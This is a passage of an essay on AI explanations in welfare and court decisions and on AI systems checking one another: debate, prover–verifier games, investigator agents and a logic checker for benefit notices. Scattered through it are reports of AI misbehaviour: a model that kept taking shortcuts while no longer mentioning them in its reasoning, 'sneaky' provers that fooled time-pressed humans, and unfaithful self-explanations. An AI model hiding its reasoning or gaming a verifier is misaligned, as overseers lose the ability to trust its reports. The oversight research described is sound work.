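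*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) tested Dutch police officers on a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, whose recommendations either agreed or conflicted with their professional intuition. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their intuition. Explanations had no effect on their trust.

The police officers seem to have used the machine to confirm what they already thought, which is nearly the reverse of automation bias. This protects people from a faulty system when the officer's intuition is sound. But it also means that a fair system can do little to correct a prejudiced officer, and an explanation won't help if it doesn't persuade her.

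Automation bias is hard to demonstrate, because people who follow an algorithm's advice against the evidence might have followed a human expert's advice too. One pair of experiments tested for this by giving participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and attributing it to either an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In the second experiment, however, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between the algorithm's predictions and the expert's. If officers behave the same way, an office will miss the problem unless it monitors whose files they overrule the model on, as well as how often they overrule it.

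An explanation designed for that problem may do better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 laypeople decided whether to grant parole. Each participant made decisions unaided, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart showing how biased the model was between ethnic groups. The researchers paired each criminal history with black and white men and women, so that ethnicity had no real link to reoffending in the task. Participants showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when unaided, and they also performed the task better.

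Adding the chart to the recommendations made decisions only marginally fairer than the recommendations alone, and this is the comparison that tests the explanation. The recommendations were already balanced, so much of any overall improvement may have come from them rather than from the chart. The charts also did not describe a real model, because the bias figures were randomly generated so that each participant saw as many "high-bias" models as "low-bias" ones. The study supports the claim that a warning about bias at the moment of decision can make people a little fairer, but a general warning, such as a sign on the office wall, might conceivably have the same effect.

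### Explanations and appeals

Explanations also affect the people a decision is about. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case in which the court had used AI. They told some participants how the AI worked, told others how it had reached its recommendation, and gave the rest no explanation. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of November 2026, explanations raised confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

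These effects are large given that everyone had lost, because people usually judge such systems by what they get from them. In Pfeuffer's experiment with 929 participants, whether the outcome was favourable predicted trust and perceived fairness better than any other single factor, including transparency. The Dublin researchers attribute most of the rise in trust to respect, since participants felt that a court that explained itself was taking them seriously. This is an old finding about courts in general. In a study without any AI, people who imagined a fair criminal hearing trusted the judge more and were less inclined to protest the ruling than people who imagined an unfair one.

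There is a good case for calling this a benefit. A person who understands why she lost can avoid a hopeless appeal, and treating people with respect has value even if no decision changes. But the legal purpose of an explanation, according to the CJEU, is to let people contest a decision. An explanation that serves this purpose should discourage appeals against correct rulings and encourage appeals against wrong ones. The reported figures are averages for an imagined ruling that was neither right nor wrong, so they can't show whether explanations help people tell the difference.

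The general explanation is more worrying than the specific one because it lowered participants' intention to appeal by almost as much, even though it could have given them little reason to think the ruling against them was correct. It described how the AI worked, but not how it had reached this recommendation. If real claimants react the same way, an authority could reduce appeals by adding a general description of its software to its decisions, but it would also lose some of the appeals that reveal the software's mistakes. An authority that cites fewer appeals as evidence that its explanations work should have to show that wrong decisions are still overturned as often as before.

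### Caseload and blame

Experiments usually give participants time and no reason to fear a supervisor. If the benefits officer has 30 flagged files to clear in a seven-hour day, she has 14 minutes for each. An explanation may well be right to point to the number of employers, but she still has to find the letter about the two bankruptcies, read it and perhaps phone someone. If she has no time for that, she will mostly just read the explanation and accept the flag.

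Paperwork can also encourage officials to accept a tool's recommendations. The British Home Office uses a tool called IPIC ("Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases") to recommend action in immigration cases. According to training manuals obtained by the campaign group Privacy International and reported on by the Guardian in November 2024, an official who accepts a recommendation clicks a button, while one who rejects it has to tick boxes and write an explanation. The Home Office says that officials review every recommendation. They may do so conscientiously, but the extra work gives a busy official a reason to agree that is unrelated to the migrant's case, and a better explanation of the recommendation would not remove it.

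The rule probably looks sensible to a manager, who wants to know why staff depart from a tool the authority has paid for. But it also means the authority collects no reasons for acceptances, including those that turn out to be wrong. Asking for one line on every decision would remove the imbalance, though with 14 minutes per file, staff would soon fall back on a stock phrase.

The officer can also blame the score if she follows it and is wrong, but if she overrules it and is wrong, the mistake is hers alone. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) note in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* that public decision-makers adopt algorithms partly to justify difficult decisions. An officer who wants to avoid blame will welcome an explanation that supports the score and have little use for one that casts doubt on it.

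*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers classifying images relied less on AI recommendations when their use of them was public. The researchers had to overrule 14% of the recommendations a comparison group had accepted to bring its reliance down to the same level. The workers whose use was public seem to have worried about looking dependent on the AI. In an office where using the model is official policy, ignoring it may be more embarrassing than following it. In both cases, concern about what colleagues and supervisors will think affects how far people follow the advice, although it has no bearing on whether the advice is right.

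### When explanations do help

Detecting fake hotel reviews remains the clearest case where post-hoc explanations helped, subject to the reservation about random highlighting. People were poor at the task, and the explanations contained much information that they had not used. Some official tasks, such as spotting a forged payslip, may be similar. Comparing two earnings figures is different because an officer can do it well without help.

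*From Text to Trust* (2025) reports that participants decided more accurately and relied on AI more appropriately when an algorithm chose which analyses they saw. They predicted people's incomes or whether offenders would reoffend, and were given an AI recommendation and a series of short analyses written by a language model, only some of which supported the recommendation. The algorithm worked out a target decision for each case and picked analyses to nudge the participant towards it, so supportive ones appeared more often when the recommendation matched the target.

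This method works only as well as the algorithm's estimate of when the AI is wrong. An office with a good estimate could instead show it to the officer, or withhold the AI's score when the score is probably wrong. The method would also make the legal position worse, because software would be steering the officer towards a conclusion it had already reached, and she might no longer contribute much judgment of her own. *Adjust for Trust* proposes a milder version that shows supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low. This should keep people from dismissing good advice without encouraging those who already trust the AI too much.

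Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations must also let people verify the advice in order to help. An officer told that "the earnings for March don't match the employer's return" can check both figures, whereas "+0.15 for irregular income" doesn't let the officer verify the advice. Guo and colleagues disagree, arguing that information that verifies nothing, such as the model's error rate, can still prompt people to make better use of what they know.

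For an officer with 14 minutes, Fok and Weld's standard still seems the better rule of thumb. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who said they relied less on the AI made more use of the underlying evidence, while those who relied on it more tended to use its explanations. The study can't show which caused which. But a link to the employer's return requires little from the office and lets the officer catch a mistake that a fluent paragraph might lead her to overlook.

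The office can test whether explanations help by using past files with known results. It can first ask officers to decide a sample with the score alone and count how many wrong flags they reject. Guo and colleagues recommend starting with such a trial without explanations, because it shows which information people are failing to use. The office can then randomly assign officers to receive either an explanation aimed at that gap or one with the same layout but random contents. If both groups reject the same number of wrong flags, the officers are not learning anything from the explanation about when the model is wrong.

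## How would one machine explain an output to another?

In 14 minutes an officer can read a page or two of explanation and look up a few documents, while a program can read thousands of pages. If explanations fail because people can't take in enough of them, a second AI system, the checker, could receive a much longer and more technical account of the 0.7, test it and tell the officer what it found. A machine-to-machine explanation is one that an AI system produces for another to use or check.

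A program's greater reading capacity does not remove every obstacle, because the theorems of Günther and colleagues about uninformative explanations apply to programs as well as people. If a set of SHAP values does not determine the model's other scores, neither an officer nor a program can infer them from those values. But a checking program can run thousands of tests of its own, which an officer has no time to do.

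### From cooperation to checking

Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, called for research on "machine interpretability", or ways to help machines understand people and each other. Weller hoped that AI agents would form general concepts and pass them on efficiently, and thought it might be easier to start with communication between machines than to make the concepts clear to people. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers and listed "machine-to-machine explanation" among 39 challenges and research directions. They traced it to only three of the papers and linked its importance to the spread of internet-connected devices.

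Several researchers who wrote about machine-to-machine explanation had cooperation in mind. In *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the recipient of an explanation can be another system, so that the two can learn or operate together. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, describe a telecommunications network run by several programs. One predicts that delays will soon exceed the agreed limit of 25 milliseconds, another finds the cause, a third looks for a new configuration and a fourth plans the change. Čyras and colleagues expect that one program will sometimes ask another to justify an intended action so that the two can reach or negotiate common goals.

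A benefits office, by contrast, uses a checker because the score may be wrong, and the supplier of the scoring model would like the office to accept the score. Weller warns in the same paper that a company can pick, from many faithful explanations, the one that serves its own goals. A message that would help a partner may therefore be poor evidence for a checker.

The idea of having AI check AI for courts and regulators is slightly older. In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) imagine a bank whose loan software rejects black applicants with credit scores as good as those of approved white applicants, although the bank had stipulated that the software must not use race or any substitute for it. A court must determine whether programmers built in the bias or the program learned it from data. They argue that no human expert could tell, and that the court needs "AI programs to examine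 AI programs". They call these programs AI Guardians and propose several types, including interrogators, auditors and onboard monitors for self-driving cars.

Their companion piece in Communications of the ACM, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, adds that people should keep the final say, and that a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees, just as a household circuit breaker is far simpler than the electrical system it protects. The comparison makes the guardian's task look easier than it is, because a breaker only has to detect excessive current, which is much easier to measure than an unjustified suspicion of fraud. Etzioni and Etzioni say much more about what guardians should do than about how guardians would work. Programmers' emails would also probably be better evidence of whether they intended a bias than any analysis of the software.

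Others have since extended the argument to government. Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI* (2025), a commentary, argues that people cannot keep up with the scale and speed of AI systems and need AI to help them. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that government has long needed experts to deal with complex matters, but that their expertise makes decisions hard for outsiders to oversee. For example, when the United States last revised its limit for fine-particle air pollution, changing one number took three years. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. Caputo suggests that agencies use AI to process claims and comments, while courts and Congress use it to examine the resulting decisions and the assumptions behind them.

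In Caputo's account, overseers would use AI to question an agency's record. Checking public decisions through machine-to-machine explanation combines this kind of oversight with Weller's interest in how much one machine can convey to another.

### A second model that explains, and one that checks

Proposals for a "second model" often mean one that explains the first model to people rather than to another machine. Jonathan Manning, in a New Zealand government blog post, describes pairing a complex model that makes the best predictions with a simpler one that gives people the most useful explanations. LIME also explains a model's outputs to people. Language models can do this in prose, though Pasquale and Malgieri object on legal grounds to using them to supply reasons for another opaque system's decisions.

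A definition in *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) distinguishes the system that explains, the system whose behaviour needs explaining, and the target group. In Manning's arrangement, the target group is the public or the officer. In machine-to-machine explanation, it is the checker, whichever system produced the explanation.

A supplier that offers "a second AI for transparency" could mean a system that writes explanations or one that tests explanations it receives from another system. The first gives the officer more to read without testing anything, while the second gives her a test result. An office could use both, with one program explaining the score, another testing the explanation, and the officer seeing only explanations that passed.

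### Measuring what gets across

Weller proposed judging an explanation by what the recipient can do with it. Agent A sends agent B a limited amount of information, and the measure is how much B improves at some task:

gain = B's performance with A's message − B's performance without it

The measure does not require anyone to define understanding or look inside B. Empty explanations also score nothing on it, though they work surprisingly well on people. Weller cites a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier. They succeeded 60% of the time without giving a reason, 94% with "because I'm in a rush", and 93% with "because I have to make copies". The last reason contains no information, so it would not improve any prediction.

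Suppose B has to predict whether A, the benefits office's model, will flag each of 1,000 new files. B is right on 700 files without an explanation and on 860 with one, a gain of 16 percentage points.

This number means little unless the message is limited. If A's 1,000 outputs were already known, the message could list them as yes or no in 125 bytes, and B would score 100% without learning anything about other files. The message could also contain all of A's 14,301 parameters, about 57 kilobytes, and B could then run a copy of A. Weller therefore wants to limit the message's size so that it has to convey something general. The office should also pick the test files after A has sent the message.

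Even with these precautions, the gain doesn't measure whether A is right. Suppose A was wrong on 100 of the 1,000 files. If B had learned to copy A perfectly, its gain would be 30 points, the highest possible, but it would repeat all 100 errors.

The gain of 16 points also doesn't show how accurate B is about the claimants, because it measures only how much B learned about A. B could be much less accurate than A or much more accurate. B's predictions differ from A's outputs on 140 files. If A was right on all 140, B's predictions match the truth on only 760 files. If the 140 include all 100 of A's errors, B's predictions match the truth on 960, because when a yes-or-no answer is wrong, the opposite answer is right.

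Weller left the choice of task open, so the office could choose one closer to its purpose. It could have B predict which of A's flags a full check would overturn, using past files with known results. An explanation that improved those predictions would help a checker do its job, even if it didn't make B better at imitating A.

*One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinvasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) applies a similar test to information that people give to machines. The information is intelligible to a machine if the machine uses it to improve its performance. In the paper's example, a program has to sort points that seem to follow no pattern. When a geographer supplies a world map, the program can infer that one group consists of port cities, and its accuracy rises from chance to 100%.

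They draw this inference in only one direction, because a machine whose performance does not improve may already have had the information. The result also depends on the recipient. In earlier research on predicting toxicity, the same added chemical knowledge raised one program's accuracy and lowered another's. An office that replaces its checker would therefore have to measure again whether the explanations help.

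### A student model that learns from explanations

The most direct way to apply Weller's measure is to train a student model. The office collects, say, 2,000 past files with the model's score for each and an explanation of each score, such as its SHAP values. A developer then trains two identical student models to predict the scores, one from the files alone and the other with the explanations as well. Both then predict the model's scores on new files without explanations. The developer must withhold the explanations at this stage because SHAP values and the average score add up to the exact score, so a student model could calculate the score by adding them up.

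If the student that had explanations predicts better than the one that did not, it learned something general about the model from them. In the two-input example it would have learned nothing from them, because a student that has seen the scores of all four types of file can already tell model f from model g. An officer who has one file and its SHAP values cannot. Some of a machine's advantage as a recipient therefore comes from seeing many files, and it would have that advantage without any explanations.

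The officer sees very little of this, because the test evaluates a method of explanation rather than a decision. The office could still use the student to flag unusual scores for her. If a student that usually predicts the model's scores well predicts 0.3 for this claimant and the model returns 0.7, the score is unusual for that model. The student may have missed a rare combination of facts, or the model may have made a mistake, so the file deserves a closer look.

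### An agent that questions the model

A checker can also send its own queries. In *Interrogating the Black Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves (2021) designed a formal dialogue between an "investigator agent" and a "suspect agent". The suspect agent is a program wrapped around the opaque system, because such systems can rarely take part in a dialogue themselves.

The process begins with a policy written as logical rules. In one example, a film recommender's suggestions must cover at least ten genres if a user enters an independent action film directed by a woman, a category with little data. The investigator turns this rule into seven topics, one for each combination of the three properties. For every topic, the suspect agent runs the recommender on matching inputs and describes the variety of each result as high, medium or low.

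Two statements conflict if their inputs are similar but their descriptions differ. A solver then finds the sets that contain no conflicting statements. In a small demonstration with ten statements, only three belonged to every such set. A strict investigator accepts a description only if it holds in all the sets, while a lenient investigator accepts it if it holds in at least one. A person can read the whole exchange afterwards.

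The benefits office could use this design to enforce a rule that a claimant's place of birth must not affect whether the office flags a file. Suppose place of birth is one of the model's 40 inputs. The exchange about the claimant would go as follows:

1. The investigator opens a topic consisting of her file and copies of it that differ only in place of birth. The permitted descriptions are "flagged" and "not flagged".
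2. The suspect agent runs the model on her actual file, gets 0.7 and reports "flagged".
3. It runs a copy that gives a domestic place of birth, gets 0.31 and reports "not flagged".
4. The two files count as similar and their descriptions differ, so the investigator records a conflict with the rule.

The officer sees the two scores and the one entry that differs. This is much more useful to her than a list of SHAP values, because she can rerun both versions and check that the claimant's birthplace makes the model rate the claim as more suspicious.

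If the scores had been the same, she would have learned much less, because the model might be using postcode as a proxy for birthplace. The investigator therefore has to change entries in combination too. If all 40 inputs were yes-or-no facts, there would be 10,700 ways to change up to three of them, and a computer running 10,000 files a second could try them all in about a second. Trying every combination of the 40 would take it about three and a half years. Even a fast investigator therefore has to choose its questions well, and Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest it could look for those most likely to expose inconsistencies.

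The definitions also need care. If two files score 0.34 and 0.36, on either side of the office's threshold of 0.35, the investigator would report a conflict even though the scores are almost the same. The office could avoid this by comparing the scores themselves. Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited where the investigator cannot construct suitable inputs or describe the outputs in the policy's terms. A language model's summaries would be hard to describe in those terms, because a phrase such as "some doubts remain" doesn't fit neatly into either of two categories.

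It is debatable whether questioning a system with hypothetical cases counts as explanation, since the investigator receives only labelled outputs and no account of how the model produced them. In *High-Stakes AI Decisions Need to Be Automatically Audited*, Etzioni and Li call this method "auditable AI" and prefer it to explainable AI. They argue that a neutral third party's questions are a better check on bias than explanations that the algorithm's creator controls.

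For a scoring model they are probably right. Each answer is an output the model computed, so its faithfulness is hardly in question, provided that the investigator is querying the same version that scored the claimant and the suspect agent reports its outputs correctly. The investigator can also test any explanation the supplier provides. For example, one run of the model can confirm or refute the claim that a regular income would have lowered the score to 0.3. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) proposes another kind of checker, which would compare an agency's explanation with encoded legal rules.

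### Two systems arguing before a judge

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In the original proposal, the judge is a person, but a weaker AI system can take that role. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the central mechanism, in which the debaters reduce a hard question, step by step, to a disagreement that a judge with limited computing power can resolve.

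Suppose, for example, that two systems disagree about the total of 1,024 payments to a claimant. Both then give a subtotal for each half of the list. Because the totals differ, the subtotals must differ for at least one half. The systems split that half in the same way, and after ten splits only one payment remains. The judge looks up that payment and sees which system was wrong, without adding anything up.

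According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Irving and colleagues proved the much more general result that debate with optimal play lets a judge with modest computing time answer any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Optimal play is a strong condition because it requires that neither side ever miss its best argument.

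In the benefits office, two language models might debate whether a claimant's March earnings give grounds for doubt. One argues that they do, because she declared £920 and her employer reported £1,150. The other replies that the employer's figure covers five weeks and the claimant's covers four, which accounts for the whole difference. The dispute now depends on the dates on the employer's return, which the judge checks. The officer sees the verdict, the disputed point and the document that settled it.

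The debaters send arguments with references to evidence, and the judge tests only the point on which they still disagree. If neither debater notices the difference in weeks, nobody raises it. The method also works best when a question breaks down into facts that someone can look up, and no single entry in a file settles whether a child's illness is "serious".

This debate also leaves the 0.7 unexplained, because the two language models are arguing about the claimant's earnings and neither has information about why the scoring network returned that number. Such a debate can help the officer find or reject a justification for suspending the payment. To learn about the score, she would have to ask a question about the network, such as whether it would still have flagged the claimant if their income had been regular. The judge could settle that by running the network once.

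Debate at least gives the officer an argument against the advice she receives, which the usual arrangement does not. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person who must accept or reject one model's answer is in what researchers call consultancy, where a single adviser argues for a single answer. In experiments, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

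*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) objects that in debate the judge in effect has one of the two powerful systems on its side, whereas oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the systems can be trusted. An office that runs both debaters on the same supplier's model has little reason to assume that one will expose the other.

### A prover and a weaker verifier

A prover–verifier arrangement needs only one powerful system, and nobody has to trust it. This system, the prover, tries to convince a weaker verifier that an output is correct. The idea comes from the theory of interactive proofs, which uses the fact that some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but someone who claims that it is not prime can send the factors 83 and 97, and the recipient only has to multiply them. No such pair exists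 for a prime number, so the recipient does not need to trust the sender.

Most real cases have no perfect test of this kind, but developers can try to train one. One method is the "prover-verifier game", which *Confirmation bias* (2025) attributes to Anil and colleagues (2021). In outline, the verifier earns a reward for judging correctly whether a claim is true, and the prover earns one when the verifier accepts its claim. If the prover finds a misleading argument that works, the verifier loses rewards and learns to discount such arguments. Developers hope that the prover will eventually do best with messages that are convincing only when the claim is true. This training needs cases with known answers, at least for the verifier. The benefits office has these for payment errors, but only because officers once checked the files by hand.

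For the claimant's score, the office could use a simpler version that needs no training. The prover searches for a change that would have prevented the flag, then sends the verifier the altered file and its new score. The search may take thousands of runs, but the verifier needs only one to confirm that the change works. If the prover also reports that no smaller change would work, the verifier needs more runs to check. For a change to two of 40 yes-or-no entries, it would need another 40 runs to make sure that changing a single entry would not have been enough. The officer would see the altered entries, both scores and a note of what the verifier had confirmed.

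According to *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, proof protocols with a single prover still require substantially more work from the verifier than debate does. The paper's approach uses the verifier's control over the execution of the AI model it is checking, an advantage that the classical theory did not assume. In principle, the verifier can return the model to an earlier point and ask a different question, and the model, unlike a human witness, will have no memory of the first one.

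The verifier can also be a person, as in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. The paper's guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose these rates are at most 20% and 10% in each round. A false claim then survives one round at most 30% of the time, and three independent rounds less than 3% of the time. But an officer who misreads a document once may well misread it again, so this calculation holds only if the rounds use different evidence or different officers.

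### Should people be able to read the messages?

Weller thought it highly desirable for people to understand what machines pass to each other, but expected that some of the structures might be "beyond easy human understanding". Saeed and Omlin likewise expect future systems to produce separate explanations for people and for machines. This may be acceptable in a telecommunications network, where engineers can measure whether delays stay under 25 milliseconds, but a benefits office can't check as quickly whether it was right to suspend someone's payment.

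The scoring network could send the checker the values of all 200 of its internal units, and the checker might detect a fault that no sentence could have conveyed. But if the checker then reported that the score was "82% likely to be sound", the officer would have two unexplained numbers instead of one. Another program could translate the internal values into English for her, but the translation would be one more post-hoc explanation, and somebody would have to test whether it was faithful.

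If the office insisted on plain language instead, the messages would lose detail and might still mislead. In the small training run that Google reported in October 2026, an accidental penalty on the model's written reasoning reduced how often it mentioned shortcuts but not how often it took them. Similarly, a prover trained to convince a verifier could learn phrases that happen to persuade that verifier, and a person reading them might see nothing wrong.

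A better requirement for decisions about people is that a person must be able to check any item in the exchange, even if nobody could read all of it. The results of the investigator's 10,700 runs would fill more than 200 pages. But each line would contain an altered file and its score, and an officer, a claimant's lawyer or a court's expert could pick any line and run it again. The disputed payment in a debate also meets this requirement, but a list of internal values does not. The office would have to keep the exchange and the exact version of the model, because a claimant might appeal months after the decision.

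## How well do machines check each other's explanations?

The closest test in public administration concerns food benefits in California. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, used a language model to translate the benefit rules and the agency's stated reasons into logic, and a separate program to test whether the two were consistent. Most other experiments use mathematics problems, computer code or quiz questions, where researchers can easily tell whether the checker was right. These experiments are better evidence of how well the designs can work than of how well the designs would work on benefits files.

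### A logic check on benefit notices

CalFresh is California's version of the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. When a county grants, refuses, reduces or ends CalFresh benefits, it must send the household a notice explaining the legal basis. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla took 50 cases from the state's public register of appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. From each decision they extracted the reason quoted from the notice, the outcome and the facts of the case. The check then has four stages:

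1. **Vocabulary.** Software extracts legal terms such as "gross income" and "household" from the state's regulations, and merges terms with nearly the same meaning.
2. **Rules.** OpenAI's language model o1 translates each provision into a logical rule that uses this vocabulary. Each rule keeps its legal citation.
3. **Case.** The same model translates the reasoning in the notice. The program adds the facts, the outcome and the rules that the notice relies on.
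4. **Test.** A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, compares the case with the rules. If they conflict, it lists a small set of provisions involved in the conflict.

In the paper's worked example, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his "gross income exceeds the gross income limit for a household of one". He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. Under the rule that o1 produced, an applicant whose gross income exceeds the limit for the household's size is not eligible. The solver found no conflict. When the researchers changed only the outcome, to "eligible", the solver reported a conflict and named the income provision.

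They reversed the outcome in all 50 cases in this way, which gave 100 tests:

| Ground | Original notices accepted | Reversed outcomes rejected | Score for naming the right provision (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student status | 90% | 90% | 0.64 |
| Income | 100% | 100% | 0.51 |
| Residency | 100% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Citizenship | 100% | 100% | 0.83 |
| Resources | 100% | 100% | 0.72 |

The paper gives an overall accuracy of 97.7%, although these rows average 98%. The F1 score is 1 if the solver names the right provision and no others. According to Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, the solver's lists consistently included the right provision, so the lower scores must come mainly from extra ones. The income score of 0.51 would mean that the solver listed about two irrelevant provisions for every relevant one. A lawyer could probably accept that, since reading three provisions is much quicker than searching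 the whole manual.

The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks because the faulty explanations were obviously wrong. Any clerk would notice a letter that approves benefits because the applicant earns too much. Errors in real notices are more likely to involve a wrong limit, an overlooked exemption or income that should not have been counted. The paper's abstract states that the method reveals violations in explanations that seem reasonable to human readers, but the reported tests include only violations that the researchers made by reversing outcomes.

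The income rule also has a gap that matters to claimants. It states when a person is ineligible, but not when a person is eligible. Suppose the man's income had been only $1,000 and the county had still refused him, citing excess income:

| Monthly income | Outcome | Can the rule, the facts and the outcome all be true? |
|---|---|---|
| $2,678 | not eligible | yes |
| $2,678 | eligible | no |
| $1,000 | not eligible | yes |
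| $1,000 | eligible | yes |

The wrongful refusal in the third row passes because a rule about incomes above the limit implies nothing about incomes below it. The solver would catch the mistake only if another rule in the set required the county to pay.

An office could close this gap by testing every refusal twice, once as it stands and once with the outcome changed to "eligible", the same reversal the researchers used to create their faulty examples. If the changed version produces a conflict, the facts and the cited rule compel the refusal. If both versions pass, as they do at $1,000, the stated reason does not support the refusal. In the 50 cases, 49 of the reversed outcomes produced a conflict, and the paper understates how well this result supports the method.

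Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla state explicitly that a failed test shows a fault in the explanation, not necessarily in the decision. Suppose a county refuses an applicant because she lives in a different county, as its residency rule requires, but its letter cites her income of $1,000 as the reason. The letter fails the double test because that income does not disqualify her. She is still ineligible because of her address, which the letter doesn't mention. The county owes her a correct letter, and perhaps a second look at the file.

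Conversely, a wrong decision passes if the facts in the file are wrong. The man in San Diego said someone had told him that his unemployment benefits would not count as income. The regulations do count them, and he lost his appeal. But the total given to the solver already included them, so the solver never tested the one point he had raised.

The solver's logic is reliable, but it depends on translations that may not be. One regulation says that a student must meet at least one exemption to be eligible. The translation printed in the paper is "if the applicant is a student, the applicant has an exemption". This leaves out eligibility, so it conflicts with the facts about any student who has no exemption, whatever the county decided. It is unclear from the paper whether this rule caused either of the two errors on student status. Because o1 translates both the law and the notice, it could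 misread a phrase the same way in both, and the solver would then find that they agree.

The benefits office with the score of 0.7 could use such a checker on its letters. It would work best on letters that cite a definite limit or condition and worst on those that apply standards such as "real doubt about entitlement", because logical rules cannot fully capture discretionary judgments, as Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla accept. It would work the same way whether an officer, a fixed formula or a neural network had produced the decision, so it could not show why the score was 0.7.

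### Does an explanation help another model predict the first?

Other researchers have tested what explanations convey about the model itself by measuring how far an explanation improves another system's predictions, much as Weller proposed.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 language models yes-or-no questions, mostly about records of people, such as whether an employee would soon leave or whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. A second model then saw a similar record, with at most two entries changed, and predicted what the first model would answer. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

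normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 70% to 79%, for example, is a normalised gain of 30%. The actual increases ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model was explaining itself, and the normalised gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

These explanations carry information, but even the best achieved only just over a third of the possible improvement. Between about 5% and 15% of them misled all five models that made predictions. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

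Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and it fell even less for the other model families. They take the difference as evidence that models have some information about their own reasoning that other models lack. That seems fair, but most of the gain evidently comes from what any competent model would say about such a record. An officer who finds a model's explanation useful may mostly be learning what a sensible person with no access to that model's reasoning would have guessed.

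Behaviour in everyday use is harder to predict. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd replies to real users' requests and edited the requests to find out what had caused them. For example, the model Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked other models to predict which edits would change a reply. Three tools that read a model's internal values did not improve these predictions. The tools usually identified both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. One tool produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a reply.

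Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model could simply run the edited request, just as the benefits office could rerun a claimant's file.

### Mathematics and code

When an answer is known to be right or wrong, researchers can count how often a checker accepts a wrong one. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the first sizeable experiment with language models as prover and verifier. The researchers trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a small model, the verifier, could check. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in an honest role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. As the models' training progressed, people working under time pressure became better at judging the honest solutions and worse at judging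 the sneaky ones.

This training made solutions easier to check but less often right. The model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoided the loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, a "translator", rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it, keeping the same answer. The solver alone was right on 57.0% of problems and the pair on 56.9%, while a model trained in the older way was right on only 22.3%. The models were small and several years old, and nobody tested whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

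Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer, even by different steps. Such a translator could give the benefits office a checkable justification for suspending a payment, but not an explanation of the score.

Checkers can also report faults that don't exist. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to grade mathematical proofs and list their errors. They noticed that a verifier rewarded only for its grades could correctly give a bad proof a low grade while citing errors that were not there, so they trained a second checker to test whether the listed errors existed. The average quality rating of the criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. The second checker supplied those ratings, so ratings by mathematicians would have been stronger evidence. The finished system scored 118 out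 of 120 on a 2024 university competition where the best human score was 90.

The model that wrote the proofs was at first poor at assessing them. When the researchers asked it to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to rate the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. This is a good reason for an office not to rely on a model's check of its own summary.

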